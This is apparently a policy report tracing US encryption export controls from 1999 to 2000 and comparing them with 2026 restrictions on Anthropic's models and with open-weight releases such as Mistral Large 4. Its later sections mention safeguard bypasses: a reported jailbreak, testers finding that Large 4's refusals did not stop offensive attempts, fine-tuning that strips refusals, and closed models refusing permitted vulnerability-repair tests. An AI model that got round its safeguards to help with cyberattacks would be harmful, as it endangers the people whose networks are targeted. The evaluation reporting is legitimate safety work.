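The German program's sales apparently did not matter, since the test depended on how its strength compared and whether buyers could get it. The board might still have argued over whether a single product was enough, or whether the program was generally available if Germany licensed its export under the Wassenaar changes of December 1998. A free program on a foreign server would have been easier to use as evidence, because the bill also counted publicly available products.

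Ashcroft thought the procedure was absurdly slow, since anyone could find out what was available in a few moments on the internet. He had brought the committee an advertisement in which the German company Siemens offered 128-bit encryption and noted that foreign customers could not get it from an American manufacturer. Under SAFE as introduced, the American firm could have exported its email program after 15 days if the program was generally available in the United States, without having to find a German competitor.

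Reinsch disliked the PROTECT test for the opposite reason. He expected the bill's broad definitions to give the board so much freedom that the Secretary would routinely have to object to its findings. He also did not want courts reviewing national security decisions. Foreign availability was one factor in licensing, he said, but Congress should not elevate it above the others. That last objection was the administration's real disagreement with Goodlatte, and Reinsch stated it more clearly than he had in 1997.

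One of his weaker objections was that the bill's 64-bit limit went beyond the 56 bits agreed at Wassenaar. The agreement allowed 64 bits for mass-market products, so his objection applied only to other products.

### The 805 products at the hearing of June 10, 1999

The committee heard evidence on the PROTECT Act the day Lance Hoffman released his survey of 805 foreign products. Senator John Kerry put that morning's *New York Times* article about the survey into the record, and Goodlatte had also brought a copy.

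Kerry read out the survey's main figures, including a rise of 22 percent since December 1997, but left out the sentence acknowledging that the survey had no evidence of actual use abroad. The article also overstated the strength of DES, including it among the ciphers that would present "formidable challenges" to government code breakers, although EFF had broken DES the previous July.

Hoffman told the newspaper that his team had bought a computer magazine at a French newsstand and found PGP and a disk encryption program on its CD-ROM. This was better evidence of easy access than the total, because it showed that French readers could get strong encryption without searching foreign websites or knowing a specialist supplier, although they still had to install it.

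Kerry told the committee he had changed his mind. He had been cautious because he had hoped American policy would slow the spread of encryption and shape demand abroad. Now he doubted that the United States could do this alone, and he had become a cosponsor of the PROTECT Act. He also asked what would happen to national security if foreign companies filled the gap and left the United States "outside of that loop". The National Research Council had raised the same concern three years earlier.

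His change of mind depends little on the missing usage figures. Even if few foreigners had installed strong encryption by 1999, a growing supply made them less likely to choose key recovery when they eventually did. But the survey probably did not change his mind, because it appeared after he had cosponsored the bill.

Ashcroft was less careful. He said Missouri constituents had been unable to send encryption to their Singapore office. This complaint was probably out of date, because the December 1998 rules already let American companies send products of any key length to their foreign subsidiaries, as Reinsch told the same hearing. Ashcroft also predicted that 128-bit encryption would almost certainly be as obsolete by 2002 as 56-bit encryption was in 1999. No plausible improvement in computers could have made up the 72-bit difference in three years.

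The administration's witnesses had gaps in their case too. James Robinson, head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, warned that the bill would soon make strong encryption easy for terrorists to acquire. But if comparable foreign products were already generally available, as the bill's test required, terrorists could acquire those anyway. His argument is stronger for people who would use whatever came with ordinary American software. He also cited encrypted files that British authorities had seized from a Northern Irish terrorist group in 1996. This was a real case of foreign use, but the police were able to read the files after considerable effort.

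Supporters of looser controls did not all agree on what exports would do. Representative Christopher Cox, who had just led an investigation into China's theft of American military secrets, cosponsored SAFE. In an article that Goodlatte submitted to the committee, Cox argued that American encryption would help Chinese dissidents escape surveillance. His argument assumes that exports would give many people protection they lacked, which is what the agencies feared. A member who thought foreign products had made the controls pointless should have expected much less change, in China or elsewhere.

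### Why the bills failed and what they achieved

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the PROTECT Act without amendment on June 23, but the full Senate never voted on it. By July 23 the House Rules Committee had five versions of SAFE, two of which would have done the opposite of what the bill's sponsor intended. As in 1997, the committee sent none of them to the floor.

SAFE never reached a floor vote, although a majority of the House supported it, including most of the leaders of both parties. The order of committees helped its opponents. Cosponsoring the bill demanded little of a member, but the committees responsible for the military and intelligence could rewrite the text, and they listened most closely to the agencies that wanted to keep the controls. Even a favorable floor vote might not have been enough, because the administration opposed the bill. Goodlatte and his 258 cosponsors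 were 31 short of the 290 votes needed to override a veto if every member voted.

Gejdenson suggested another reason in 1997. If a president relaxed the law and someone then used encryption to injure an American, people would blame the president. A president was much less likely to hear about a company that lost a contract abroad. That imbalance made presidents and legislators cautious, even when they accepted that foreign products existed.

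The bills still gave the industry a way to pressure the administration. The computer companies had unusual allies, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative Eagle Forum, which both backed SAFE in 1997. In March 1998 more than 100 companies and organizations, among them Microsoft and the National Rifle Association, formed Americans for Computer Privacy to lobby against the controls. That month Gore wrote to the Senate's Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, that the administration wanted cooperative solutions instead of domestic controls. Soon afterwards, Commerce Secretary William Daley said the policy was right but its implementation was a failure.

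By June 1999 Reinsch was telling senators that the administration neither wanted nor needed a new law, because it could adjust the regulations itself. He promised another review that year. This was a concession, but relaxing the rules by regulation would also let the administration avoid the parts of the bills that concerned it most, which would have made foreign availability a binding test and required it to explain license refusals to a court.

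In September the administration announced that firms could export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review. The Congressional Research Service concludes that this settled the congressional debate without legislation. Some privacy groups still wanted Congress to write the new policy into law, because a future administration could reverse the regulations.

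## The liberalization of 1999 and 2000 and its causes

In the summer of 1999 an American company could already export retail encryption software with 56-bit keys to almost any customer. Denning and Baugh explain that it generally needed an individual license to export software with longer keys and no key recovery, unless the customer belonged to a favored group, such as banks or foreign subsidiaries of American companies. A programmer needed a license to post encryption source code on the internet, even if she gave it away.

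By late October 2000 most of these requirements were gone. The administration removed them with an announcement and two rules, which affected three exporters of 128-bit encryption as follows:

| Exporter | Summer 1999 | Promised on September 16, 1999 | From January 14, 2000 | From October 19, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller of retail software | License for most customers | No license after one review | No license after one review, even for governments | Same, but no waiting for 23 countries |
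| Seller of a custom system to a foreign government | License | License | License | No license for governments of the 23 countries |
| Programmer posting free source code | License | No specific promise | Notice by email | Same, and free compiled programs too |

### The announcement of September 1999

According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), the new policy had three principles. The government would review each product once before export, receive reports afterwards on where it went, and keep the power to refuse sales to foreign governments and militaries. The last principle did not apply to retail products. Companies could not export encryption products to the seven countries the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism (Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria).

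Commerce Secretary William Daley confused matters by telling reporters that non-government customers could receive products "with a key length of 64 bits". The White House fact sheet released that day, *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999), described the policy as covering products of any key length.

The announcement did not change the law. The administration promised to publish the new rules by December 15, after consulting the industry, but published them a month late.

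### The rule of January 2000

The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office that licensed exports, issued the January rule, *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). The rule let companies sell encryption of any strength to any non-government customer outside the seven countries. A company submitted its product for review and could start exporting after 30 days unless the bureau told it otherwise. If the bureau had already reviewed a 56-bit version, the company could lengthen the keys and send a letter certifying that it had changed nothing else.

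The new rule let the Brazilian firm buy the 128-bit email program after 30 days, without the help it would have needed from an advisory board under the PROTECT Act. The American seller no longer had to point to a German competitor, because the rule did not depend on whether foreign companies sold similar products.

To sell to governments without a license, a company had to show that its product was retail. A retail product was available to the public in shops, by mail or online, had encryption that users could not easily change, and needed little help to install. Large network routers and products customized for one buyer did not qualify. A company building a secure network for a foreign ministry therefore still needed a license, although the bureau said it might look favorably on civil uses.

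The rule changed most for programmers. They could post encryption source code without a license or review if the code was publicly available and they charged no royalty on products made with it. They only had to email the bureau the web address or a copy of the code by the time they posted it, which the bureau estimated would take five minutes.

Anyone in Iran could download the code from a public web page, so the rule also stated that posting it did not count as knowingly exporting to a prohibited country. It let programmers help foreigners working with the code, so a programmer in Boston who found a mistake in OpenSSL could now send the correction to London.

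### The rule of October 2000

The second rule, also titled *Revisions to Encryption Items* (Bureau of Export Administration, 2000), took effect on October 19. It followed a European Union regulation from the same year that eased encryption exports among the 15 member states and eight other countries (Australia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Poland and Switzerland). American companies could now ship to the same 23 countries as soon as they had submitted a product for review.

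Exporters no longer had to treat governments in those countries differently from other customers, except when selling tools designed to break encryption. The rule also covered those governments' offices in other countries. An American company could sell a custom system to the French embassy in Brazil without a license, but still needed one to sell the same system to a Brazilian ministry.

Programmers gained the right to export free compiled programs on the same terms as free source code. The January exception had covered only source code, which was of little use to people who could not compile it.

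### What the government kept

The government still reviewed most strong commercial products. Reinsch told reporters that one purpose of the reviews was to decide whether a product was retail, which was hard to tell from a diskette. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, complained that companies often sent only marketing material instead of the technical information he wanted.

Companies also had to report many exports every six months. The October rule dropped this requirement for retail operating systems and ordinary desktop programs such as browsers and email, but the bureau raised its estimate of the time needed for a report from four hours to eight.

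To enforce the limits on government buyers, the January rule required online sellers of non-retail products to check each foreign downloader's internet address for signs of a government, such as ".gouv" or ".mil". The buyer also had to confirm that the software was not for government use. A foreign agency could probably get around these checks with a private email account, but a company was unlikely to sell an agency a large system unknowingly.

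The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) records 1,094 license applications processed in fiscal year 2000, 37 percent fewer than the year before, even though the old rules applied for the first three and a half months. The bureau approved 842 and denied nine. From January to September it also reviewed 1,077 items with keys above 64 bits and classified 65 percent of them, about 700, as retail. Those products could go to most foreign governments without a license, which left large gaps in the remaining control on government buyers.

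Some of this system is still in place. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2004), the successor to the export bureau, added the European Union's new members to the list of favored countries and gave itself the power to demand more technical information about a product at any time. In a later rule, it abolished the exception for key-recovery products as obsolete. In June 2026 the Commerce Department still had a separate licensing policy for encryption.

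### Foreign competition as the official reason

Officials cited foreign competition from the start. Cohen, Reno and colleagues (1999) wrote in their report to the president, *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century*, that the old balance had become harder to preserve because electronic commerce needed strong encryption, foreign products were improving, and vendors and ways to distribute software were multiplying. They added that American companies believed foreign manufacturers threatened their markets, but gave no estimate of lost sales.

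The growth of electronic commerce helps explain why the foreign availability argument worked better in 1999 than in 1993. The National Research Council had warned that foreign suppliers could gain an opportunity once customers needed real security. On this account, foreign products became a greater threat because more customers wanted the security they offered.

The Commerce Department made a similar argument after the change. In its 2001 report, the Bureau of Export Administration wrote that the new policy responded to the international market and would keep American companies in the lead. But it also claimed that the remaining controls worked, because foreign production was concentrated in countries that generally shared American security concerns. It quoted Clinton's 1996 finding that exports could do harm even if comparable foreign products existed. So the department accepted foreign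 competition as a reason to change its policy, but not as grounds for an exporter to challenge the controls.

Foreign competition is a good explanation for opening the whole commercial market, since any business abroad might choose a foreign supplier. But foreign products cannot have improved enough in three months to explain why the administration opposed the PROTECT Act in June 1999 and then announced a policy in September that went further than the act for many customers.

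### Congress and the election

The announcement followed a schedule that Vice President Gore had set exactly a year earlier, on September 16, 1998, when he presented the previous relaxation and called for another review in a year. This was before the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein and before Goodlatte reintroduced SAFE. Those events may have affected what the administration decided in 1999, but they don't explain why it announced a decision that September.

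The pending bills help explain why the administration offered so much and why it acted by regulation, since most of the House had cosponsored SAFE. At the White House briefing, Steinberg said the president would veto any encryption bill that failed to protect national security and law enforcement. Hamre said that SAFE and PROTECT had removed the two things Defense needed, a meaningful technical review and reports on exports. Both bills did include a shorter review.

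The administration opened most of the commercial market itself, which gave the industry much less reason to keep fighting for a law. But Congress had not forced the administration to act, because SAFE was stuck in the Rules Committee and its supporters could not count on overriding a veto.

There is less evidence for an electoral motive. Gore was running for president and had reason to want good relations with the computer industry. He had announced the 1998 changes at the White House's *Press Briefing by the Vice President* (1998). But when a reporter asked how closely Gore had been involved in the 1999 decision, Attorney General Janet Reno could recall about two meetings with him. The October 2000 rule came out nineteen days before the election, but the European Union's regulation explains its timing. The approaching election may have made officials more willing to settle with the industry,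 but it does not explain any particular provision.

### Broken keys and the new standard

EFF had already broken DES by the time the administration relaxed export controls on 56-bit products in September 1998. The 56-bit limit was therefore hard to defend to customers who wanted security, even if no foreign company had offered them anything better.

But the broken keys do not explain why the government largely gave up key length as a limit for commercial customers. It could have moved the limit to 64 bits, as the Wassenaar states had done for mass-market products, and raised it again later. Hamre objected to keeping such a system. He said the complexity of the old rules, which treated countries, industries and key lengths differently, led to mistakes and security risks.

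The government's own plans were another reason to stop raising the limit in small steps. It was then choosing the Advanced Encryption Standard, which would use keys of at least 128 bits. Cohen and colleagues expected that it could become as common as DES. A 64-bit limit would have prevented American companies from freely exporting products that used the new standard, while a 128-bit limit would have allowed exports that a key search could not break. In October 2000 the government chose Rijndael, a cipher designed by two Belgians, as the standard.

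### Why source code was freed in January

At the September briefing and in their report to the president, officials made no promises about published source code. According to the Congressional Research Service, an early draft of the rule also left it out, and industry and privacy groups criticized the omission. The final rule relaxed controls on source code. The Bureau of Export Administration said this was partly to take account of "the 'open source' approach to software development", but did not give its other reasons.

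The Bernstein case was probably one of the causes. The Ninth Circuit panel had objected to a system in which a scientist needed an official's permission before publishing code. Under the new rule, he only had to tell the government where he had posted it. This removed the license requirement challenged in the lawsuit, and the same notice was enough for public code whose users had to pay royalties. A policy designed only to help hobbyists or protect sales would have had less reason to drop the license requirement for public code both with and without royalties.

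The evidence is circumstantial, because no official said the lawsuit had caused the change. The Ninth Circuit had also withdrawn the panel's opinion in September 1999, so the government was under no order to lift controls on anyone else's code. But it still faced a rehearing it might lose, and the draft's critics may have given it a convenient way to avoid that risk.

Foreign availability alone does not explain the timing well. The government first loosened the rules for banks, online merchants and 56-bit products, even though source code was the easiest kind of encryption to get abroad. Walker had shown Congress DES code from Finland in 1993, and an American who posted the same code added almost nothing to foreign supply. If foreign availability had determined the order, published source code would have been decontrolled first.

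### Why exports to allies were freed in October

The European Union's regulation is the best-documented cause of any of the changes. Companies had warned the Commerce Department that the Union might free its encryption trade, and in January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration promised that American exporters would not be at a disadvantage if it did. On July 17, after the Union had acted, the administration announced it would follow, and the October rule covered the same 23 countries.

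Commenters on the January rule had also asked the United States to match any European action. The Bureau of Export Administration's *U.S. Updates Encryption Export Rules to European Union and Other Trading Partners* (2000) said the United States was doing so to keep American industry competitive. Without the new rule, a German company could have shipped a product to a Dutch ministry while its American competitor was still waiting for a license.

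This explains why the United States freed sales to allied governments but kept licenses for most others. It had become easier for European companies to sell strong encryption to one another's governments, and the United States copied that relaxation after Aaron had spent years asking allies to adopt American controls. Earlier developments do not account for the list of countries. European companies had been making strong encryption long before 2000, the bills had been around for years, and DES keys had been broken since 1997.

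### What the agencies got instead

Hamre denied that the White House had sacrificed national security to the industry. He said the Defense Department had written the first draft of the new strategy, because it depended on commercial networks and needed strong encryption to protect them. He also said the agencies would need new tools and a large research program, part of whose budget he could not discuss. Officials had good reason to present a united front, so his account may overstate the agencies' enthusiasm. But the policy did preserve the controls they cared about most. Hamre added "Because we insisted on it" when Daley gave a vague answer about why exports to governments still required licenses.

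Hamre's explanation of the reporting rules fits this account. When a reporter asked why the government wanted to know where a product had gone after it was too late to stop it, he said officials needed to understand the environment so they could develop tools to stay ahead of it. The NSA could learn from technical reviews and sales reports what products it would encounter and where, even if it could no longer keep them off the market.

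Reno wanted similar help for the police. On the day of the announcement, Clinton sent Congress the Cyberspace Electronic Security Act (*Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Legislation on Security of Electronic Information*, 1999). It would have authorized $80 million over four years for an FBI center to help investigators deal with encryption, and protected investigators' methods from disclosure in court. It would also have set rules for obtaining keys that people had left with third parties, without requiring anyone to leave one. An earlier draft would have let investigators delay telling people about a court-ordered search. According to the ACLU's *Clinton Administration Relaxes Encryption Rules*, the administration dropped that provision, which privacy advocates had denounced.

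The prospect of new tools may explain why the agencies accepted a policy they had opposed for years. *Rendering Unto CESA?* recounts that Representative Weldon, a longtime supporter of the controls, could not understand the change. He reminded officials that they had often warned Congress of serious danger if encryption became freely exportable. Reno acknowledged to reporters that the new policy would lead more terrorists and criminals to use encryption, and that the police would have to find other ways to get evidence.

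But the proposed law cannot have been a condition for relaxing the controls. On January 7, 2000, Reno, Hamre and Daley wrote to the House majority leader that the bill was critically important, according to Nextgov's *Clinton aides fight for cybersecurity bill* (2000). The Commerce Department published its rule a week later anyway, and the administration relaxed the controls further in October, though nobody introduced the bill in that Congress. The agencies may have received money for new tools through other budgets, but Hamre said they would have needed to do the research under any export policy.

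### How much foreign availability explains

Foreign availability explains the direction of the policy better than its timing or details. Walker had shown in 1993 that foreigners sold DES programs, and the government had its own evidence of foreign products by 1995, but it kept most of its controls until 1999. If the existence of these products had been enough to change the policy, the government should have acted well before then.

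The foreign supply of strong encryption grew in those years, but allied governments' declining willingness to restrict it may have mattered more. Officials had publicly defended the controls as a way to make key recovery a world standard, and by early 1999 even France had abandoned its own system. With no world standard in prospect, the administration had lost its main public reason for delaying strong encryption.

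The controls that survived are also hard to explain by foreign availability. A government outside the 23 countries could buy encryption from a Swiss or Israeli company, yet an American company still needed a license to sell that government a custom system. The United States kept this control because foreign governments were important intelligence targets, whether or not they had other suppliers. It dropped the license requirement for sales to ordinary businesses even where nobody had shown that a comparable foreign product existed.

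Even so, most of the other pressures would have been weaker without foreign supply. The industry could not have complained convincingly about lost sales if its customers had no other suppliers, and the European Union's regulation would have posed little threat if European companies had nothing to sell. Foreign products probably made the controls too damaging to keep indefinitely, but it took growing demand for encryption, pressure from Congress and the courts, and the failure of key recovery abroad to change the policy.

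## Restricted and openly released AI models in 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI company, that it needed an export license to give any foreign person access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released them days earlier. The department had controlled exports of commercial encryption since the end of 1996, but it had never before enforced an export restriction on an AI model. Until then it had restricted the chips that train and run models.

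### The letter to Anthropic

The department issued the order in a letter that it did not publish. According to an article in the National Law Review, the letter reportedly relied on the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the current export rules, and on the part of the EAR that restricts exports to foreign military intelligence. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that the department cited a possible "jailbreak", a way to bypass the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks.

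*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the order covered foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad. Both models were *closed*, which means Anthropic kept the weights to itself and sold access over the internet. It could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy. The encryption controls never had this effect, because software already installed abroad kept working regardless of what the US government later decided.

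A second letter on June 26 exempted "certain trusted partners". Fable 5 became available again on July 1, 19 days after the first letter, with additional safeguards, but Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions in July. The government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI reportedly gave the government the right to approve certain customers.

None of this appeared in the Federal Register. Commerce had also used a private letter in April 2025 to stop Nvidia from selling one of its chips to China, and the public learned of that letter only from Nvidia's financial filing.

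The best-documented reaction from an allied government is President Macron's. In June, at a G7 summit lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, he warned that America could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. He said this would hurt both the American AI companies and the economies that relied on them.

### Whether rival releases were a response

Rival developers released models within days. Z.ai, a Chinese company, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 13 and advertised it as a model without borders. The next day, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sakana, a Japanese company, released Fugu Ultra and promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser write that all three announcements were responses to the directive.

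The directive may have prompted the announcements, but it can't have prompted the development of GLM-5.2, because training a large model takes months and Z.ai had one day. Rio's developers had less to do, since they started from a finished model, but two days is very little time even for that. The directive could have changed the release date, the license or the advertising. Sakana's slogan obviously refers to it. For the other two, Graylin and Rosenwasser rely on the order of events and on how Z.ai marketed its model, and they cite no evidence that anyone moved a release forward.

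Demand for open models began before June. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models by the time of the directive or very soon after. Most of that growth must have come before the directive.

The French company Mistral is a harder case because it had enough time to respond. It introduced Mistral Large 4 on October 6, almost four months after the letter to Anthropic. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that training took roughly two months, so Mistral could have started after June 12. But it had already published the weights of its previous large model, Large 3, under a more permissive license. It also trained Large 4 on chips bought with money from an earlier funding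 round, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. The €3 billion it raised in September 2026 came too late to pay for them.

The directive gave Mistral a better sales argument. Pierre Stock, its vice president for science, told Journal du Net that nobody could cut off access to a model whose weights were copied all over the internet. His colleague Guillaume Lample said customers had complained that they had no access, or only tightly limited access, to closed models for defending their networks. Mistral probably would have released Large 4 anyway, but might have emphasized cybersecurity less.

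### Mistral Large 4

*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Mistral published the weights on October 29, two days later than planned. The Large 4 weights are the leading example so far of capable open weights from an allied state.

The model has about one trillion parameters. According to the documentation published with the weights, about 52 billion of them are active at a time, though Mistral had given the number as 49 billion in early October. The Austrian site news.at reports that the model contains 128 specialized subnetworks, four of which work on each step together with one that is always active.

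The license is a modified version of the MIT license, a standard permissive license for free software. Anyone can use the weights commercially, train them further and build them into a product, but a company needs a separate agreement with Mistral to sell access to the model as a service. Large 3 had no such condition. A foreign competitor of Anthropic therefore cannot sell Large 4 over the internet without that agreement, although a bank or ministry can run it for itself.

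Running it takes much more equipment than running SSLeay or PGP did. A compressed version of the weights is about 610 gigabytes and would take some 80 minutes to download over a one-gigabit connection. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that it needs four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips, which are made for data centers. Unsloth, a start-up, has compressed the weights to between 233 and 378 gigabytes, small enough for the largest Apple desktop computer, but nobody has published a measurement of how much worse this makes the model. Most individuals can't run the full model at home, though a medium-sized company could buy or rent the hardware.

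Mistral tested the model in public for about three weeks before it released the weights. Ordinary users got a monitored version that blocked malicious requests. Cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities got a less restricted version to find out what it could do in an attack. Mistral acknowledges that the model could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted the safeguards accordingly. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is also working with the model.

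The safeguards are hard to rely on once the weights are public. In its October 29 post, Mistral reports that Large 4 refused 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests in three standard sets of test prompts, more than any other open model Mistral tested. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, refused 94 percent in the same comparison. Yet British and American government testers had found in July that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. A high refusal rate on test prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse in practice. Users may also be able to remove an open model's refusals by training it further.

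### How much computing the training took

Mistral has not said how many calculations the training required, but a rough estimate is possible. The company used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centers, which its executives rounded to 4,000 when speaking to reporters.

1. Two months is about 60 days, or 5.2 million seconds. With 3,800 chips, that makes 19.7 billion chip-seconds.
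2. The November 2026 export rule on chips gives a starting point for their speed. It sets a limit of 12 million units of processing performance, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates to about 750 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. That is 16,000 units per chip. A unit is a trillion operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, so an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers.
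3. Assume that a Blackwell chip is 2.5 times as fast, at 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second.
4. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data. Assume that they reach 35 percent of their maximum speed.

Multiplying these gives 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Less efficient chips could lower the total to about 10^25, and training with faster 8-bit arithmetic could raise it to about 4 × 10^25. If the three weeks of extra training in October used all of the same chips, they would add about a third.

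An American rule of January 2025, which the Commerce Department never enforced, set a threshold of 10^26 training operations for controlling the weights of closed models. By this estimate, Large 4 probably used between a tenth and a half of that, so the rule would not have covered it even if Mistral had kept the weights secret.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties even for free models. Mistral's Large 4 is probably above that threshold, but the margin is too small to be sure, and the company's documents do not give the model's status.

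Lample estimates that most Chinese laboratories use two to three times as many chips as Mistral, and that the largest competitors have between several hundred thousand and a million. One Australian wrote all the ciphers for SSLeay, whereas even Mistral's modest project needed a data center drawing about 10 megawatts and thousands of chips from Nvidia, an American company.

### How far behind the leading models it is

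Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. Its own charts mostly support this, but they do not support its further claim that the model leads open-weight benchmarks in defensive security:

| Open-weight model | Country | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | Artificial Analysis Cyber Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 41% | 19.7% | 51% |
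| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 31% | 19.3% | 57% |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 40% | 17.8% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 21% | 17.3% | 41% |
| Beam 1.0 | United States | 3% | 2.9% | 34% |

Another Chinese model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 56 percent on the Cyber Index, which measures how well a model finds, reproduces and repairs software flaws. Large 4 leads GLM-5.3 by one point on Terminal-Bench and trails it by one point on a combined coding index, although it used 47 percent fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Mistral says Large 4 is the best Western open model on the general intelligence index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, but Chinese models rank above it. Lautier puts it fifth among open models.

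The best closed models are further ahead. In blind comparisons of code, graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, to Large 4 in 78 percent of cases. They preferred Large 4 to each of the three Chinese open models in the study.

Cybersecurity scores can hide this gap. Mistral points out that Large 4 scored 82 percent on a test in which the model reproduces a real software flaw and then patches it, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored near zero. Their scores were low because they refused to do the task. The refusals matter to a company that needs the work done, but the scores don't show which model is more capable.

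In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared Kimi K3 with leading American closed models, after switching off the closed models' safeguards. One benchmark used 41 recent flaws in a browser component. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which was the most serious result, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws. Another test simulated an attack on a company network that took 32 steps to complete. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading closed models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven of ten for the strongest closed models.

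The open models were clearly behind, but one of them could already break into a weakly defended network from start to finish. The testers called their assessment preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from only one benchmark. Large 4 came out later and scored higher than Kimi K3 on the Cyber Index, but that index measures something different.

In May 2026, the American center judged one Chinese open model to be about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it judged another to be comparable to an American model released about six months earlier.

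### Japan, Canada and South Korea

No other allied developer seems to have released comparable weights. In July the National Law Review wrote that Mistral was the only company outside the United States and China that people consistently described as close to the frontier. By one count, the 50 top-ranked models all came from those two countries.

Sakana's Fugu Ultra is Japan's best candidate, but Graylin and Rosenwasser do not describe it as an open-weight model, and "frontier capability" is Sakana's own description. South Korea reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national model program because Naver had relied on other developers' pre-trained components. Mistral claimed in October that Large 4 led open-weight models from outside China on the Cyber Index by a wide margin. If so, no Japanese, Canadian or Korean open model on that index came close at the time.

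Some other national models depend on Chinese weights. The United Arab Emirates built K2 Think on Qwen, and Singapore moved its main model to a Qwen base. These models resemble the foreign editions of PGP more than SSLeay, because their makers adapted work already published by developers in another country.

### American rules on published weights

The United States first added controls on model weights to the EAR in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The EAR still listed Clinton's 1996 encryption order among its legal authorities. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. BIS, which administers the EAR, would normally refuse licenses for countries outside a short list of allies. The rule also covered closed weights that foreigners had trained in facilities built around American chips.

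Open weights were exempt. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, so were closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if their training had passed the threshold of 10^26 operations. In effect, the rule contained an automatic test of availability. The control on a closed model would end, without an official finding, once someone published the weights of a more powerful one. The open model didn't have to be foreign or widely used.

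The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left the text in the regulations until a new rule repealed most of it in November 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). The new rule took effect on November 19 and removed the export classification for model weights (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). The control on foreign-trained weights depended on that classification, so it presumably no longer applies to anything.

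American export rules therefore contain no special control on published weights. A French company can publish them without U.S. approval, and Americans can download them. The Commerce Department exempts most publicly available software from its rules, and it has not excluded weights from that exemption as it did encryption in the 1990s. American companies also publish models, including Reflection AI's Beam 1.0 in the table above.

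The repeal left in place the power that Commerce used against Anthropic. The June letter reportedly relied on other parts of the regulations, and the department could send another one. It is less clear whether such a letter could stop an American company from publishing unreleased weights. The company could argue that published material is exempt, and Commerce could answer that the weights were not yet published when the letter arrived.

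The government has also kept its controls on chips, including those made abroad with American technology. The November rule requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center in any country if the center will supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other states. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that the bureau has the legal authority for all of this, since the bureau had earlier asked Congress for a law to allow it. The rule also added license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but not France, so Mistral can generally keep buying American chips to train its next model.

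## Whether the encryption precedent applies to open weights from allied states

Suppose the United States banned or required licenses for building, releasing or using AI models above a stated level, and France did not. Mistral, a French company, could keep publishing weights that the US rules restricted, and Americans could keep downloading them. Several writers have used the encryption controls to predict how such rules would fare, but they disagree about what the controls showed.

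### Three readings of the 1990s

Woodward and Rogoyski make the familiar argument that the controls "failed" because cryptographic knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and that open weights raise the same problem. Graylin and Rosenwasser reach a similar conclusion without relying on the encryption precedent. They argue that three years of chip controls did not keep Chinese models from catching up, and that denying foreigners American AI leads them to look elsewhere.

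A lot of history supports this side. The controls could not stop PGP or SSLeay from spreading, even though foreigners had to scan PGP from books and write SSLeay themselves, and nobody has to rebuild Large 4. The controls had some effect on ordinary users of exported browsers, but they failed against anyone determined to encrypt, and a regime meant to stop terrorists is mostly concerned with determined people.

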